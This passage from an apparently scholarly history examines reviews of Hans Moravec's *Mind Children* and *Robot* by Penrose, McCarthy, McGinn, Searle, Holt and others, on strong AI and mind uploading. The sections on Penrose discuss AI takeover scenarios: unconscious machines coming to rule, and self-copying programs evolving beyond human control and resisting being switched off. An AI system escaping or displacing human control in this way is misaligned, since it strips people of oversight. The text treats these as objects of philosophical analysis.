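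Chapman reminded readers that artificial intelligence had already been through one boom, in the 1980s, when the Department of Defense paid for research on smart weapons and investors backed new companies, nearly all of which were gone by 1999. He took his main philosophical objection from John Searle of the University of California, Berkeley, who argued, in Chapman's version, that a computer only follows instructions in sequence, while meaning is what matters in a brain. Chapman called the argument "devastating" and complained that none of the new books dealt with it. Even if Searle is right, his argument counts only against strong AI, not against Moravec's forecast of what robots will do.

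Rob Kling, who organized the symposium, objected to the forecast by asking where superintelligent machines would come from: "Do they grow, do they spring up or are they built by companies?" Companies build what customers order, and manufacturers wanted robotic arms for particular jobs. Hardly anyone was asking for a machine that could think about everything. Kling also said that people in 1999 were suffering from computers that were too stupid, and his prime example was the year 2000 problem. Programmers had written years with two digits, and organizations around the world were paying to correct them before 2000.

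Kling's argument is a good reply to Moravec's claim that intelligent machines are inevitable because each step will profit someone. If a welding arm does not need to reason, its maker has no motive to make it more intelligent. Moravec's schedule, however, depends on customers who want one robot for many different tasks, such as a household robot that cleans and cooks. Nobody could buy such a robot in 1999, so the lack of orders was poor evidence of how many people would want one that worked. Kling showed that Moravec's claim depends on a guess about the market, but he had no better information about that market than Moravec did.

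Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas, compared intelligent machines to nuclear weapons. He thought artificial intelligence was one of the half-dozen greatest challenges in science and believed that people had a duty to investigate the mind. But he told Chapman that knowing how to split atoms does not mean people should build an arsenal that could destroy life. He suggested that perhaps people should know about intelligent machines the way they know not to touch a hot stove. Kuipers thought scientists could learn how to do something and then decide against it, whereas Walker had concluded from Los Alamos that they cannot stop.

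Mark Williams's view was closer to Kuipers's. In *On our way to the technorapture*, published in the technology business magazine *Red Herring*, Williams (1999) placed *Robot* between a book about Americans who expect the end of the world and Stewart Brand's book about a clock meant to run for 10,000 years. He saw a resemblance between Christians awaiting the Rapture, when they believe God will carry believers up to heaven, and technologists awaiting the Singularity. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose idea the Singularity was, predicted that minds more intelligent than humans would appear between 2005 and 2030 and build still more intelligent ones, after which nobody could foresee events. Williams thought that, for many people, the Singularity appealed to the same religious impulse as the Rapture.

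He admired *Robot* nonetheless. He wrote that the second half "rises to a kind of cold, appalling poetry" and admitted he had understood just enough of the last two chapters to know he should read them again. He reported that robots would push people out of every labour market. He also mentioned, as part of Moravec's plan for the Exes, that people with robotic additions would be dangerous, but did not pursue the point.

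Williams objected to the idea that all of this must happen. Vinge had argued that advances in automation bring such advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Williams answered that many different futures were still possible. He counted six billion human brains, each performing 20 million billion computations a second (200 times Moravec's figure) and able to join with others in large networks, and he did not think that so much intelligence should submit to "a vague notion of inevitability". But Vinge had not denied that humanity was intelligent enough to choose another course. He had argued that competitors would not agree on one, and their combined intelligence does not help them agree. Williams put his hope in Brand's clock, which might at least get people used to thinking beyond the next quarter.

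### Work and immortality

*Mind Children* was notorious for the robot surgeon, and by 1999 several reviewers were writing about pensions. The table shows how much attention each reviewer gave to lost jobs and to immortality.

| Review | Work and income | Mind transfer or immortality |
|---|---|---|
| Kirkus Reviews, September 1988 | Nothing | One sentence |
| Perrin, October 1988 | Much of the review, through Japanese factories | Nothing |
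| Waldrop, January 1989 | Brief, as something Moravec neglected | Nothing |
| Leithauser, January 1989 | Nothing | Main subject |
| Publishers Weekly, 1998 | Leisure and shared wealth | In passing, as an idea from *Mind Children* |
| Kirkus Reviews, 1998 | Plenty for everyone and a long retirement | Nothing |
| Taylor, November 1998 | Nothing | Only that the Exes are ex-humans |
| Platt, December 1998 | Opening subject | Nothing |
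| Walker, February 1999 | One phrase about retirement | Main subject |
| Dewdney, February 1999 | The end of capitalism, taxes and pensions | In passing |
| Chapman, March 1999 | Market demand for robots, nothing on lost jobs | Several sentences |
| Williams, June 1999 | The loss of all labour markets | In passing |

Reviewers of *Robot* wrote more about work than reviewers of *Mind Children* had, but this did not displace immortality, which had received little attention in the earlier reviews. Only Leithauser had made immortality his main subject, in 1989, and neither of the two newspaper reviewers of *Mind Children* mentioned it. Reviewers also wrote more about work because *Robot* covers it more fully. Waldrop had complained that Moravec said very little about employment, and *Robot* has a chapter on how people will live without jobs.

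Publishers Weekly, Kirkus, Platt and Dewdney wrote about leisure, plenty and generous pensions, so "lost jobs" is also the wrong name for what most of these reviewers described. Only Williams wrote of people being pushed out of work with little suggestion that they would enjoy it. Waldrop had asked in 1989 what humanlike robots would do to people's sense of purpose. Moravec's pensions provide an income but do not answer that question. Among the reviewers of *Robot*, only Platt came close to addressing it, in his remarks about contented hunter-gatherers.

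## Two scientists on Mind Children: John McCarthy's report and Roger Penrose's review

Nearly two years before press reviews of *Mind Children* appeared, someone, almost certainly John McCarthy, wrote to Howard Boyer at Harvard University Press advising him to publish the book. McCarthy had founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec built his robot. A draft of the letter, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), survives among old Stanford computer files, with a file date of 31 December. It has no name under "Sincerely", only the postscript "I'll take the cash." But the file is in an area marked JMC, McCarthy's initials, and another draft there, McCarthy (1990), *Another try at review of Penrose for Reason*, has a copyright line with his full name.

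McCarthy had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s. He had also been one of Moravec's two thesis advisers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*, a curriculum vitae. The draft does not mention this connection, though Boyer may well have known of it.

### Nine things to fix

McCarthy supported publishing the book because he thought readers would find many of its ideas interesting. He expected it to sell to people with a scientific or technical bent. He wrote that most readers, "like me", would find some of the ideas convincing and others not, but he did not tell Boyer which ones had convinced him.

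The rest of the letter lists nine corrections, many of them small. McCarthy pointed out that John von Neumann's name ends with two n's. He wrote that Enrico Fermi was mainly a basic researcher, and that his widow would be offended to see him called a Manhattan Project scientist. He also said that Moravec overstated how many steps a computer needs to multiply two tables of numbers, and treated a whole class of hard problems as equivalent when only the hardest ones are. He wanted Moravec to credit the science-fiction story "Waldo" with the idea of a mechanical hand that amplifies force. McCarthy thought the story was "by Waldo somebody", but Robert Heinlein wrote it. He also mistakenly thought that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, was built at the Aberdeen Proving Grounds in Maryland. Engineers built it at the University of Pennsylvania and later moved it to Aberdeen.

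Surprisingly, McCarthy did not use the letter to continue his old argument with Moravec over whether computers needed more speed or only better programs. His only complaint about the projections of computer speed was that they were well known. In his private notes for the letter he called them "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He could accept them and still believe that computers needed only better programs, because faster computers would not necessarily be intelligent.

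Two of his requests concern the book's larger claims. He told Boyer that many of the ideas for building extremely small computers "involve wishful thinking", and that Moravec did not sufficiently acknowledge this. He also suggested that Moravec might elaborate the chapter on personal identity, "What am I?". He gave no reason, and may have found the chapter unconvincing or merely too short.

McCarthy raised no moral objection to the replacement of human beings and mentioned no danger from machines. Boyer had presumably asked him whether the book was worth publishing, and a reader can recommend a book even if he would hate to live in the future it describes. Still, McCarthy did include a remark about Fermi's widow, which was a side matter. The closest he came to a larger doubt was the last line of his notes, a page number followed by the words "hierarchy, inevitability", which he left out of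 the letter.

### Three views of what a computer can do

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, reviewed *Mind Children* in the New York Review of Books on 1 February 1990, under the title *Matter Over Mind*. He had already published a rival book, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), which argued that the human mind does something no computer can do. Time's *Those Computers Are Dummies* reported that the book had become a best-seller.

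Penrose thought the future of civilization depended on whether human thought is only computation. If it is, computers will eventually take over every activity that now needs human intelligence and become people's masters. Otherwise, they will stay subservient. He complained that people who doubt that thought is computation risk being called unscientific or mystical, and that anyone "browbeaten" into accepting it seems bound to accept the takeover as well. To widen the choice, he set out three views that a reasonable person might hold.

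One is strong AI. Penrose stressed that on this view it doesn't matter whether the computation runs in a brain, an electronic machine or "a system of cogs and wheels".

Penrose associated another view with the philosopher John Searle. On this view, the brain is a physical object and presumably obeys equations, so a large enough computer could solve them and control a robot just as a human would. But the computer would feel no pain or hope and would understand nothing, because calculating what a brain does is not the same as doing it. Searle corrected a common misreading of his position in a letter to the New York Review of Books about its review of Penrose's own book. He held that a conscious machine would need the relevant causal powers of a brain, not that a machine must be unconscious because it is made of transistors.

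Penrose himself thinks a computer could not even imitate a conscious brain. His view depends on the fact that some kinds of question have definite answers that no program can always find. One example is whether a list of rules for swapping some strings of letters for others can turn one given string into another. The answer is always yes or no, but mathematicians have proved that no program can answer every question of this kind. If the laws that govern the brain are also beyond the reach of any program, the brain can be entirely physical and still be impossible to simulate by computation. In a précis of his book, Penrose wrote that such a process probably belongs to the gap between quantum physics, which describes very small things, and the classical physics of everyday objects. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of that gap.

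Readers of sci.nanotech, an online discussion group, were arguing about the review before its issue date. Lovejoy (1990), in *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec*, asked why an artificial brain could not use whatever physical process a natural brain uses, since evolution had built one. The group's moderator, who signed himself JoSH, correctly replied that Penrose had allowed for this. Penrose wrote that an adequate simulation would have to use "the very physical action that underlies actual consciousness". His feasibility objection therefore applies to computers built on principles known in 1990. Engineers who discovered the missing physics might still build Moravec's mind children using a different kind of device.

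Waldrop and Leithauser had already complained that Moravec did not argue for strong AI, but both were willing to proceed as if it were true. Penrose thought it was false. He could excuse Moravec for not knowing Penrose's own view, which was new, but found it "somewhat disconcerting" that Moravec had not addressed the view Searle had been promoting for years.

### Retinas and spiders

Penrose was fairly generous about Moravec's dates. He noted that others had made rasher predictions by comparing the speeds of transistors and neurons, and that Moravec had taken more care by starting from the retina. If strong AI is right, he wrote, Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one", though forty years might be too short. But he thought scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do to put much confidence in an extrapolation from one of them.

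This criticism is modest if it means only that Moravec underestimated the size of the brain's task, since even a hundredfold error would delay the date by only about thirteen years. But if some other part of the brain does a different kind of work from the retina, no multiplying factor will correct the estimate, because nobody can say how many instructions a second a job needs if nobody knows how to program it.

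Penrose also questioned Moravec's account of consciousness. Moravec had suggested that the parts of the brain that sense and move may have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious part. Penrose asked how, if computation produces awareness, the smaller part could be conscious while the much larger part was not. A supporter of strong AI can reasonably answer that awareness depends on the kind of computation, not the amount. But Moravec would then have to identify that kind, and calling consciousness "emergent" does not identify it.

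Moravec believed that the robots of the 1950s had matched bacteria and that those of the late 1980s matched spiders. Penrose said he would like to see a spider-sized robot spin a web. More seriously, he argued that "equivalence" is the wrong word for such comparisons. A spider's nervous system is specially adapted to keeping it alive and helping it breed, and nobody asks it to do the enormous calculations that scientists give to computers. A general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider does could also do vastly more, so it would be far superior to the spider, not equivalent to it.

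Moravec can partly accept this. His figure for the brain estimated what a general-purpose machine would need to do the brain's job, so it already includes the extra computation needed when a computer does work that nerves do in their own way. And if Penrose is right about spiders, the same should hold for people. A robot that could do everything a person does would also calculate millions of times faster and never forget a telephone number, so it would be superior from the start. Penrose's correction weakens the evidence that robots were keeping to Moravec's timetable, but for anyone who accepts strong AI, it brings the takeover closer to the moment of human equivalence.

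### A patient who fades

Penrose quoted Moravec's description of the robot surgeon's operation at length and found it horrific, although Moravec had evidently meant it to be reassuring. Penrose did not doubt that people would volunteer if the operation ever seemed practical. But he thought the button that lets the patient compare the program with the living tissue would be no protection. Many parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have subtle functions, and a patient might well not notice when a small part had been "inactivated". Later losses might be even harder to detect, because less of the conscious self would remain to notice them. The patient's awareness would gradually disappear, whatever the computer could do afterwards.

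People with brain damage sometimes fail to notice large losses. A few patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can still see, but others can tell they are blind because they walk into furniture. Penrose wrote as if Moravec's surgeon had switched off part of the brain, but in Moravec's procedure a program sends the rest of the brain the same signals that the tissue used to send, so the patient would not make such mistakes.

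An exact replacement would indeed leave the patient with nothing to report, because the activity of the remaining tissue would not change at all. This differs from the reason Penrose gave, and it does not depend on the losses being subtle or on too little of the patient being left.

But this reply does not show that awareness survives. Lovejoy granted that a machine's behaviour can be tested, but wrote that it is "NOT clear that identical behavior proves identical internal phenomena".

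Supporters of strong AI can strengthen their case by asking about the middle of the operation. On Penrose's account, a patient with half a brain might have only half their former awareness. They would still say, with apparent sincerity, that colours were as bright as ever. They would reason and remember normally but be badly mistaken about their own experience, and no question would reveal the mistake. Such a person is hard to believe in, which is a good reason to think that experience depends on the brain's function rather than its tissue. This isn't proof, because anyone who agrees with Searle already accepts that a machine could describe a sunset without experiencing anything, and may also accept that a patient could lose half their awareness without noticing.

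The fading argument suits Searle's view better than Penrose's own. If strong AI is true, the patient's consciousness need not fade, since the program would be conscious too. If Searle is right, the patient can fade out completely even though the button test succeeds and the surgeon and family believe the operation has worked. But if Penrose is right, no program could match the tissue exactly, and the mismatch should eventually show. For example, the patient might lose the ability to follow a new argument, and other people could see this even if the patient could not. Surgeons would therefore probably discover the problem with their first volunteers.

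### Where the science ends

Penrose objected to Moravec's plan to revive the dead by running history backwards, and this objection did not depend on any theory of consciousness. Moravec had reasoned that because computers can already predict where planets and spacecraft will go, future computers might "retrodict" every detail of the past. Penrose called this "a total misconception". He wrote that no conceivable increase in computer power would make it possible, and that nobody could measure the present state of the world anywhere near accurately enough to begin.

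He did not explain further, but the planets are a poor guide to most of what happens on Earth. A small error in Mars's position today leads to a small error in its position last year, but small errors about turbulent air grow quickly. If an error doubled once a day, a year's calculation would multiply it by about 10^110, and Moravec wanted to go back thousands of years. Believers in strong AI and pattern identity should find this as damaging as anyone else, because even if a person is a pattern, someone still has to recover that pattern.

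Penrose also objected to Moravec's claim that a person's identity could pass to a computer that had "merely acquired masses of information" about them. Strong AI implies that a machine running the right program has a mind, but not that the mind is a particular person's. A program written from someone's letters and habits might have a different mind, or simply be a good imitation. This is the closest the review comes to a survival objection, though Penrose cited the claim as an example of Moravec's wilder speculations and did not develop the objection.

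Penrose had many other examples from the book. In one, creatures in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of squares, become aware of themselves, talk to their programmer and escape into the real world. In another, a "doomsday computer" works by destroying enormous numbers of universes, or in a milder form only copies of its operator. Penrose's main complaint was that Moravec presented the book as a serious account of the future without making clear which parts were established fact and which were "wild speculation". He thought science fiction could be valuable to scientists as well as fun, and he recommended reading the book with enjoyment and a good deal of scepticism.

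Three years earlier, McCarthy had asked for more frankness about wishful thinking, so two scientists who disagreed about nearly everything else in artificial intelligence found the same fault. Someone at the publisher may have noticed it too. According to his curriculum vitae, Moravec published "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction" in a paperback science-fiction series in February 1988, eight months before the book came out. Its first two parts were about "superdense computers" and time and "alternity". The book Penrose read still had a computer made of neutron-star matter and another that destroys universes, so a good deal of similar material seems to have stayed in, whatever Harvard left out.

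McCarthy found the book's early history of computing dull and would have liked less of it. Penrose thought Moravec was at his best when describing what computers and robots had actually achieved, but was surprised that he had left out Alan Turing's work on the nature of computation and the code-breaking machines at Bletchley Park.

### Unconscious rulers and programs that evolve

Penrose gave two warnings that had not appeared in the newspaper reviews of 1988 and 1989. In the better known one, he supposed that Searle is right but that the people who build robots believe in strong AI. Computers would then do everything better than people, "conceivably even within the forty-year period", and would take over without being conscious. If people gave up only their authority, they would live under machines that felt nothing. If they also gave up their bodies, as Moravec hoped some would, the world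 might look much the same, with busy machines talking about their hopes and childhoods, but nobody would be experiencing any of it.

This warning applies even if the robots never rebel or malfunction. They could treat people politely and pay their pensions on time, and every patient could report that the operation had gone well. People would still have acted on a mistake about consciousness, and no one would be left to discover it. Better software safeguards would not help, because the robots' behaviour would not reveal the mistake. The warning counts as a danger objection because nobody would have chosen this outcome. It also means that whether succession is desirable depends on the question Moravec had passed over, since even someone who would gladly hand the world to conscious machines has no reason to hand it to unconscious ones.

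Penrose's other warning responded to Moravec's chapter on computer viruses, which he found interesting. Malicious programmers were already writing programs that copied themselves from machine to machine, and others were writing "antibodies" against them. Penrose feared that such programs might begin to mutate and evolve by natural selection outside human control. Moravec had written that "the fun has just begun", and Penrose was alarmed that he could calmly look forward to such systems taking over once people could no longer control them in any way. Natural selection among living things is ruthless, Penrose wrote, but it has had billions of years of practice. He found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust a similar process among programs.

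The comparison overstates how safe biology is. Natural selection remains dangerous to the creatures subject to it, even after its long history, and most of the species that ever lived are extinct. This strengthens the warning, because selection favours whatever copies itself best, and nothing in the process will correct the result if those programs are bad for people.

The table shows how the warnings depend on Penrose's three views. He answered the first two questions himself, and the answers to the other two follow from his arguments.

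| | If strong AI is right | If Searle is right | If Penrose is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can computers do everything people do? | Yes, though perhaps not within forty years | Yes, conceivably within forty years | No |
| Who ends up in charge? | Conscious machines | Unconscious machines | People |
| What does the surgeon produce? | A conscious program | An unconscious program that behaves like the patient | A program that fails to match the patient |
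| Can evolving programs escape control? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Penrose did not expect unconscious machines to rule, because he did not believe computers could become capable enough. The warning assumed a view he rejected, and he gave it for people who might be wrong about that view. The warning about evolving programs applies whichever view is right, because a program, like influenza, can spread without consciousness or understanding.

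That is a problem for his more comforting conclusion. If his view was correct, he wrote, computers would never achieve genuine understanding, and human beings would go on supplying society's guidance and motivation. But people can lose control of something that understands nothing. His argument about the mind gives a reason to expect that computers will not outwit people, but not that people will always be able to switch them off.

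### Moravec's answers

Moravec's curriculum vitae lists a reply, "Open Letter to Roger Penrose", dated February 1990, the same month as the review. In 1992 the Library and Information Technology Association printed the eight-page *Letter from Moravec to Penrose*, probably the same text, in a collection called *Thinking Robots*.

Moravec's fullest answer came after Penrose published a second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The philosopher David Chalmers invited Moravec to review it for the journal *PSYCHE*, and Moravec wrote a comic dialogue, *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995). In it, he attacks Penrose's main argument that the mind is not a computer, which Penrose based on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

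Gödel showed that any consistent and sufficiently powerful set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The statement amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules proved it, it would be false. So if the rules prove only true statements, they cannot prove this one, and it is true. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that it is true, and that the mathematician's mind therefore cannot be working by those rules, or by any others that a computer might follow.

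In a scene in *Shadows of the Mind*, a human explains this to a proud robot, which seems to lose its reason and has to be shut down by a secret control. In Moravec's continuation, the robot wakes up and the human turns out to be Penrose in a mask. The robot points out that it can assert the troublesome statement too, by using its own rules, which differ from those the statement is about. Penrose answers that another statement must defeat the robot's own rules. The robot offers him one in return: "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Penrose cannot believe it without making a mistake, which is exactly what the sentence means, so the robot can see that it is true.

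Moravec's fictional Penrose objects that this is only a trick of sloppy English, whereas the statement about the robots is precise mathematics. The objection has some force, because Gödel's method produces a definite statement about numbers, and nobody has shown that the English sentence corresponds to one. The robot replies that Penrose has never seen the precise statement. He has a name for it and instructions for writing it out, the robot says, but the robots' reasoning program is too long for him to read in a lifetime.

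The more important disagreement is about mistakes. A mathematician can see that Gödel's statement is true only by knowing that the rules never go wrong, and nobody knows this about a set of rules complicated enough to describe a human mind. Human mathematicians also make mistakes. JoSH had made the same criticism in *MY review of Penrose* (1990), where he called Penrose's error the "superhuman human" fallacy. He wrote that Gödel proved formal rules cannot be both complete and consistent, and that "the human mind isn't complete OR consistent". The artificial intelligence researcher Alan Bundy made a related criticism in *On the Nature of Mathematical Judgement* (1990), writing that Penrose was ambiguous about which procedure for forming mathematical judgements he meant, and that Penrose's argument fails once the ambiguity is resolved.

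Moravec also tried to explain why mathematical insight feels like direct contact with the truth. His example was a geometry theorem prover that Herbert Gelernter wrote in the 1950s. Before trying to prove a proposition, the program measured a diagram to see whether the proposition looked true, and gave up if it did not. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lines come out unequal, but the check still made the program much more powerful. Moravec suggested that human intuition works like a far better version of this check, fast and slightly unreliable, and specialized for the everyday physical world. His suggestion shows how people could come to have strong mathematical intuitions without new physics, though it does not prove that the mind is a computer.

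Penrose answered nine of the *PSYCHE* commentators together, and his reply names both Moravec and McCarthy. McCarthy had by then written an imaginary conversation between Penrose and a computer program for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. He still resented the debate in 2006, when he complained in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mathematics mailing list, that as far as he had seen Penrose never gave references to his critics, which left him free to restate their objections as he pleased. The *PSYCHE* reply is at least a partial exception.

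Most researchers in artificial intelligence reject Penrose's view today, as they did in 1990, when Marvin Minsky told *Time* that Penrose was "just plain wrong". Nobody has demonstrated a process in the brain that a computer could not in principle simulate, and nobody has proved that there is none. Neal (1990), in *Re: Another letter to the New York Review*, described what good evidence would look like. Suppose Penrose announced that he could solve the problem about strings of letters that no program can solve in general. People bring him harder and harder cases, and he proves right whenever somebody later works out the answer. It would then be reasonable to conclude that his brain did something beyond computation, but no mathematician has managed anything like this.

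JoSH had put the opposite test more briefly: "if we can build 'em smart, he's wrong." Computers now do much work that people in 1990 would have said required understanding. A defender of Penrose can reply that the machines still do not really understand it, as Moravec's comic Penrose does whenever he is losing. But anyone who accepts that computers may do everything a mind does, and denies only that they understand, has given up Penrose's view for Searle's, and the warning about unconscious rulers then applies in full.

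Moravec did not answer that warning in the dialogue. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, he treated Searle's view as an old intuition at odds with the new sciences of the mind. Moss (1999) mentioned in *Re: Paths to Uploading* that *Robot* has a small comic strip about someone called Roger.

The dialogue does touch on the loss of control, perhaps unintentionally. The robots have kept Penrose alive far beyond a normal lifespan, out of fondness, and celebrate his birthday as their biggest holiday. They have scanned his brain and can predict what he will say. Penrose's own scene ends with the human using his secret control to stop the robot. In a stage direction, Moravec explains that the robot was only pretending to be shut down.

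## Philosophers and literary scholars on mind as pattern

Moravec used the idea of a pattern to explain both what a mind is and what makes someone the same person over time, but these need separate arguments. Suppose a clinic scans a violinist's brain and runs the result on a computer, which starts to chat about her concerts. The computer might have a mind, or it might only produce the sentences she would have produced. If it does have a mind, she may have woken up in the computer, or a second person may now remember her concerts. Philosophers who wrote about *Robot* and its rivals in 1998 and 1999 argued mostly about whether a program can have a mind and hardly discussed whose mind it would be.

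### McGinn and the Chinese room

Colin McGinn, then at Rutgers University, reviewed *Robot* in the *New York Times* alongside books by Kurzweil and Gershenfeld, and liked Kurzweil's best. *Book Reviews of ROBOT* dates the review to 3 January 1999. Kurzweil's online library lists it under 3 November, which must be a mistake, because Moravec answered the review on 7 January.

McGinn largely accepted the technical forecasts but objected to what the three authors assumed about consciousness. According to a summary in Tech Monitor, he thought they relied too much on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He regarded the test as an application of behaviourism, the doctrine that psychologists should study only what people do, and wrote that even psychologists had abandoned this doctrine long ago. He also criticized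 the three for assuming that people could build a conscious machine while knowing so little about how the brain produces consciousness.

The complaint about ignorance is a stronger objection to Moravec's confidence than to his forecast. Bakers made bread rise for thousands of years before anyone understood yeast, and engineers might also make a conscious machine without knowing how they had done it. But they would not know whether they had succeeded, and if McGinn is right about the Turing test, they could not use it to find out. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review for applied mathematicians, Case (2000) agreed that Moravec's argument depends heavily on the test but was much less troubled by this. He asked when it becomes pointless to deny that computers have learned to think.

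McGinn also relied on John Searle's Chinese room argument, which he called "devastating". Searle, who first published the argument in 1980, imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols in a rule book, which is a computer program, and passes back the symbols it lists in reply. If the program is good enough, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running the program does not make the computer understand Chinese either.

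Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, replied that computer scientists find this argument absurd. He estimated that a person would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work, and billions of scratch notes, to produce each second of intelligent conversation. The person would be a cog in "a vast paper machine", and the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. Philosophers call this reply, which was already old, the systems reply. In an earlier exchange in the New York Review of Books, its defenders had accused Searle of misunderstanding it.

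The figure of 50,000 years is low by Moravec's own reckoning. A person who takes one step a second completes about 1.6 trillion steps in that time, but *Robot* puts the work of a brain at 100 trillion instructions a second. At that rate, each second of talk would take about three million years. The lower figure would be right only if conversation needed about a sixtieth of the brain. The exact number matters little to Moravec's argument, which was that people imagine a man with a book, and their confidence that nothing in the room understands Chinese comes from a picture that is wrong by an enormous factor.

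This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but it does not show that the paper understands anything. Searle answered the same reply from Kurzweil in an exchange in the New York Review of Books on 20 May 1999. He said he had never supposed that anyone could carry out all the steps. He argued that the man fails to understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole system has no way to do so either. Kurzweil had written, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." That proves that a whole can understand something its parts do not, but not that this system does.

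As a roboticist, Moravec could have given a stronger answer. Searle's room has no eyes or hands. In a robot, the symbol for a cup appears when the camera is pointed at a cup, and it guides the hand that picks it up. Searle's answer to this was that a camera only sends more symbols into the room. But symbols that reliably lead a hand to a cup seem to have something to do with cups, so it is harder to insist that they are meaningless than that slips of paper are.

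Moravec argued instead from the everyday practice of programmers. The same pattern in a computer's memory may stand for a number at one time and a snippet of sound at another. In a weather simulation it may be a humidity, and in a robot a belief or a goal. He thought philosophers like McGinn and Searle could not accept that "real meaning can be found in mere patterns". The examples give him little support, since a pattern stands for humidity only because a meteorologist has decided that it should, and the machine contains no humidity.

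### Searle's review of Kurzweil

Searle made almost exactly this point three months later in "I Married a Computer", published in the New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999. He was reviewing Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, not Moravec's work, but Kurzweil also expected people to move their minds into computers.

Searle granted all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power for the sake of argument, but replied that a computer simulation of a brain would no more be conscious than a simulation of a stomach could digest a pizza. He also distinguished features of the world that exist whether or not anyone notices them, such as a banknote's chemical composition, from those that depend on people's attitudes, such as its status as money. Searle put computation in the second group. The changing voltages in a pocket calculator count as adding two and two only because people have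 assigned meanings to them. If he is right, computation cannot be what makes a brain conscious, since a person can be in pain without an observer to interpret the pain.

Kurzweil had tried to answer the first objection with implants. Surgeons already replace part of the hearing system with electronics, so it seems they could keep replacing parts until nothing of the original brain was left. Searle replied that if the replacement parts have the brain's power to cause consciousness, this physical power matters, and Kurzweil has given up his claim that people are software. The same reply applies to Moravec's robot surgeon, whose test shows only that the computer sends the right signals.

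Moravec wrote to the editor again. He repeated much of his letter about McGinn, including the 50,000 years, but added a new argument about the view that a machine's thoughts exist only for its observers. People who talk to an intelligent robot, he argued, will attribute beliefs and feelings to it, along with the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings to others. A robot with that ability can apply it to itself, and then it has an inner life from its own point of view, whatever anyone else thinks.

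This idea is attractive, and it explains why a robot might sincerely claim to be conscious. But if a robot's beliefs exist only because observers interpret its circuits in a certain way, then so does its belief about itself. Moravec needed at least one attribution that did not depend on an outside interpreter, and he assumed that self-attribution was one. Searle had pointed out that he could easily make his computer print "I am conscious". Moravec would reply that his robots do far more than that, which is true, but he did not say what the extra complexity adds besides more behaviour.

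Neither the *Times* nor the *New York Review of Books* seems to have printed the letter Moravec wrote to it. His website links to the first letter beside McGinn's review, but there is no sign of it in the *Times*. The second is dated 7 January 1999, three months before the issue it answers, so Moravec probably reused the heading of the first. Kurzweil's website reproduces the second as *Letter from Hans Moravec* and lists it as published in the *New York Review* on 25 March. That date is also earlier than the issue's, but Moravec could have sent the letter then, because magazines often go on sale before their cover date. The magazine's exchange of 20 May contains only Kurzweil's letter and Searle's reply.

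### Holt's waterfall

Jim Holt reviewed *Robot* in *Lingua Franca*, a magazine about academic life, in autumn 1998. He thought the book was really two books, a sober one about robotics and a "lotus-eating" one about the future and metaphysics.

Holt had "the gravest doubts" about Moravec's dates. In the 1950s Herbert Simon had boasted that a program that proved theorems in geometry solved the problem of how mind and body are related, and Marvin Minsky had once promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Holt allowed that the shortage of computing power might be temporary. He thought software was the harder problem, because the most trivial everyday inference may draw on almost anything a person knows. Without that background knowledge, he wrote, the best medical program would prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle. He also doubted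 that anyone would pay for a robot that could do everything a human can, when human beings are already so cheap to produce.

Holt set these doubts aside and turned to Moravec's metaphysics, where he thought the logic went wrong. He argued that a mind can move from a brain to a computer only if strong AI, which he called functionalism, is true. He took his objection from Hilary Putnam, a philosopher who had once been a leading supporter of functionalism.

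Putnam's argument applies to any object whose physical state never exactly repeats, such as a waterfall. Anyone can label its states at four successive moments A, B, C and D, then write a key that pairs them with the steps of a program. Someone else can write a different key for the same states.

| Moment | State of the waterfall | Read as a traffic light | Read as a chess game |
|---|---|---|---|
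| 1 | A | Red | White moves a pawn |
| 2 | B | Green | Black moves a pawn |
| 3 | C | Amber | White moves a knight |
| 4 | D | Red | Black moves a knight |

The waterfall's states must not repeat, because each state can have only one meaning in a given key. If the waterfall returned to state A at moment 3, A would have to mean both red and amber. Since the waterfall never repeats a state, the list can continue indefinitely, and someone with enough patience could pair the water's states with every step of a neighbour's thinking. If running the right program is enough to have a mind, the waterfall has the neighbour's mind. Holt concluded that anyone unwilling to believe this should give up the idea that computation alone creates minds.

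Defenders of strong AI, including the philosopher David Chalmers, have a good reply. A machine runs a program only if its parts are arranged so that it would also have taken the correct step from any other state it could have been in. A real traffic light, for example, would have done something different if a pedestrian had pressed the button. A robot's computer meets this condition, but the waterfall does not, because its key describes only what did happen, and someone had to write it afterwards by looking up the right answers.

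Moravec instead accepted that rocks and waterfalls have minds. As a Platonist, he believed that mathematical objects exist whether or not anything physical represents them, and that a soul is one such object, an abstract set of relationships. Holt quoted him as conceding that anything, even a rock, can be interpreted as having consciousness and intelligence.

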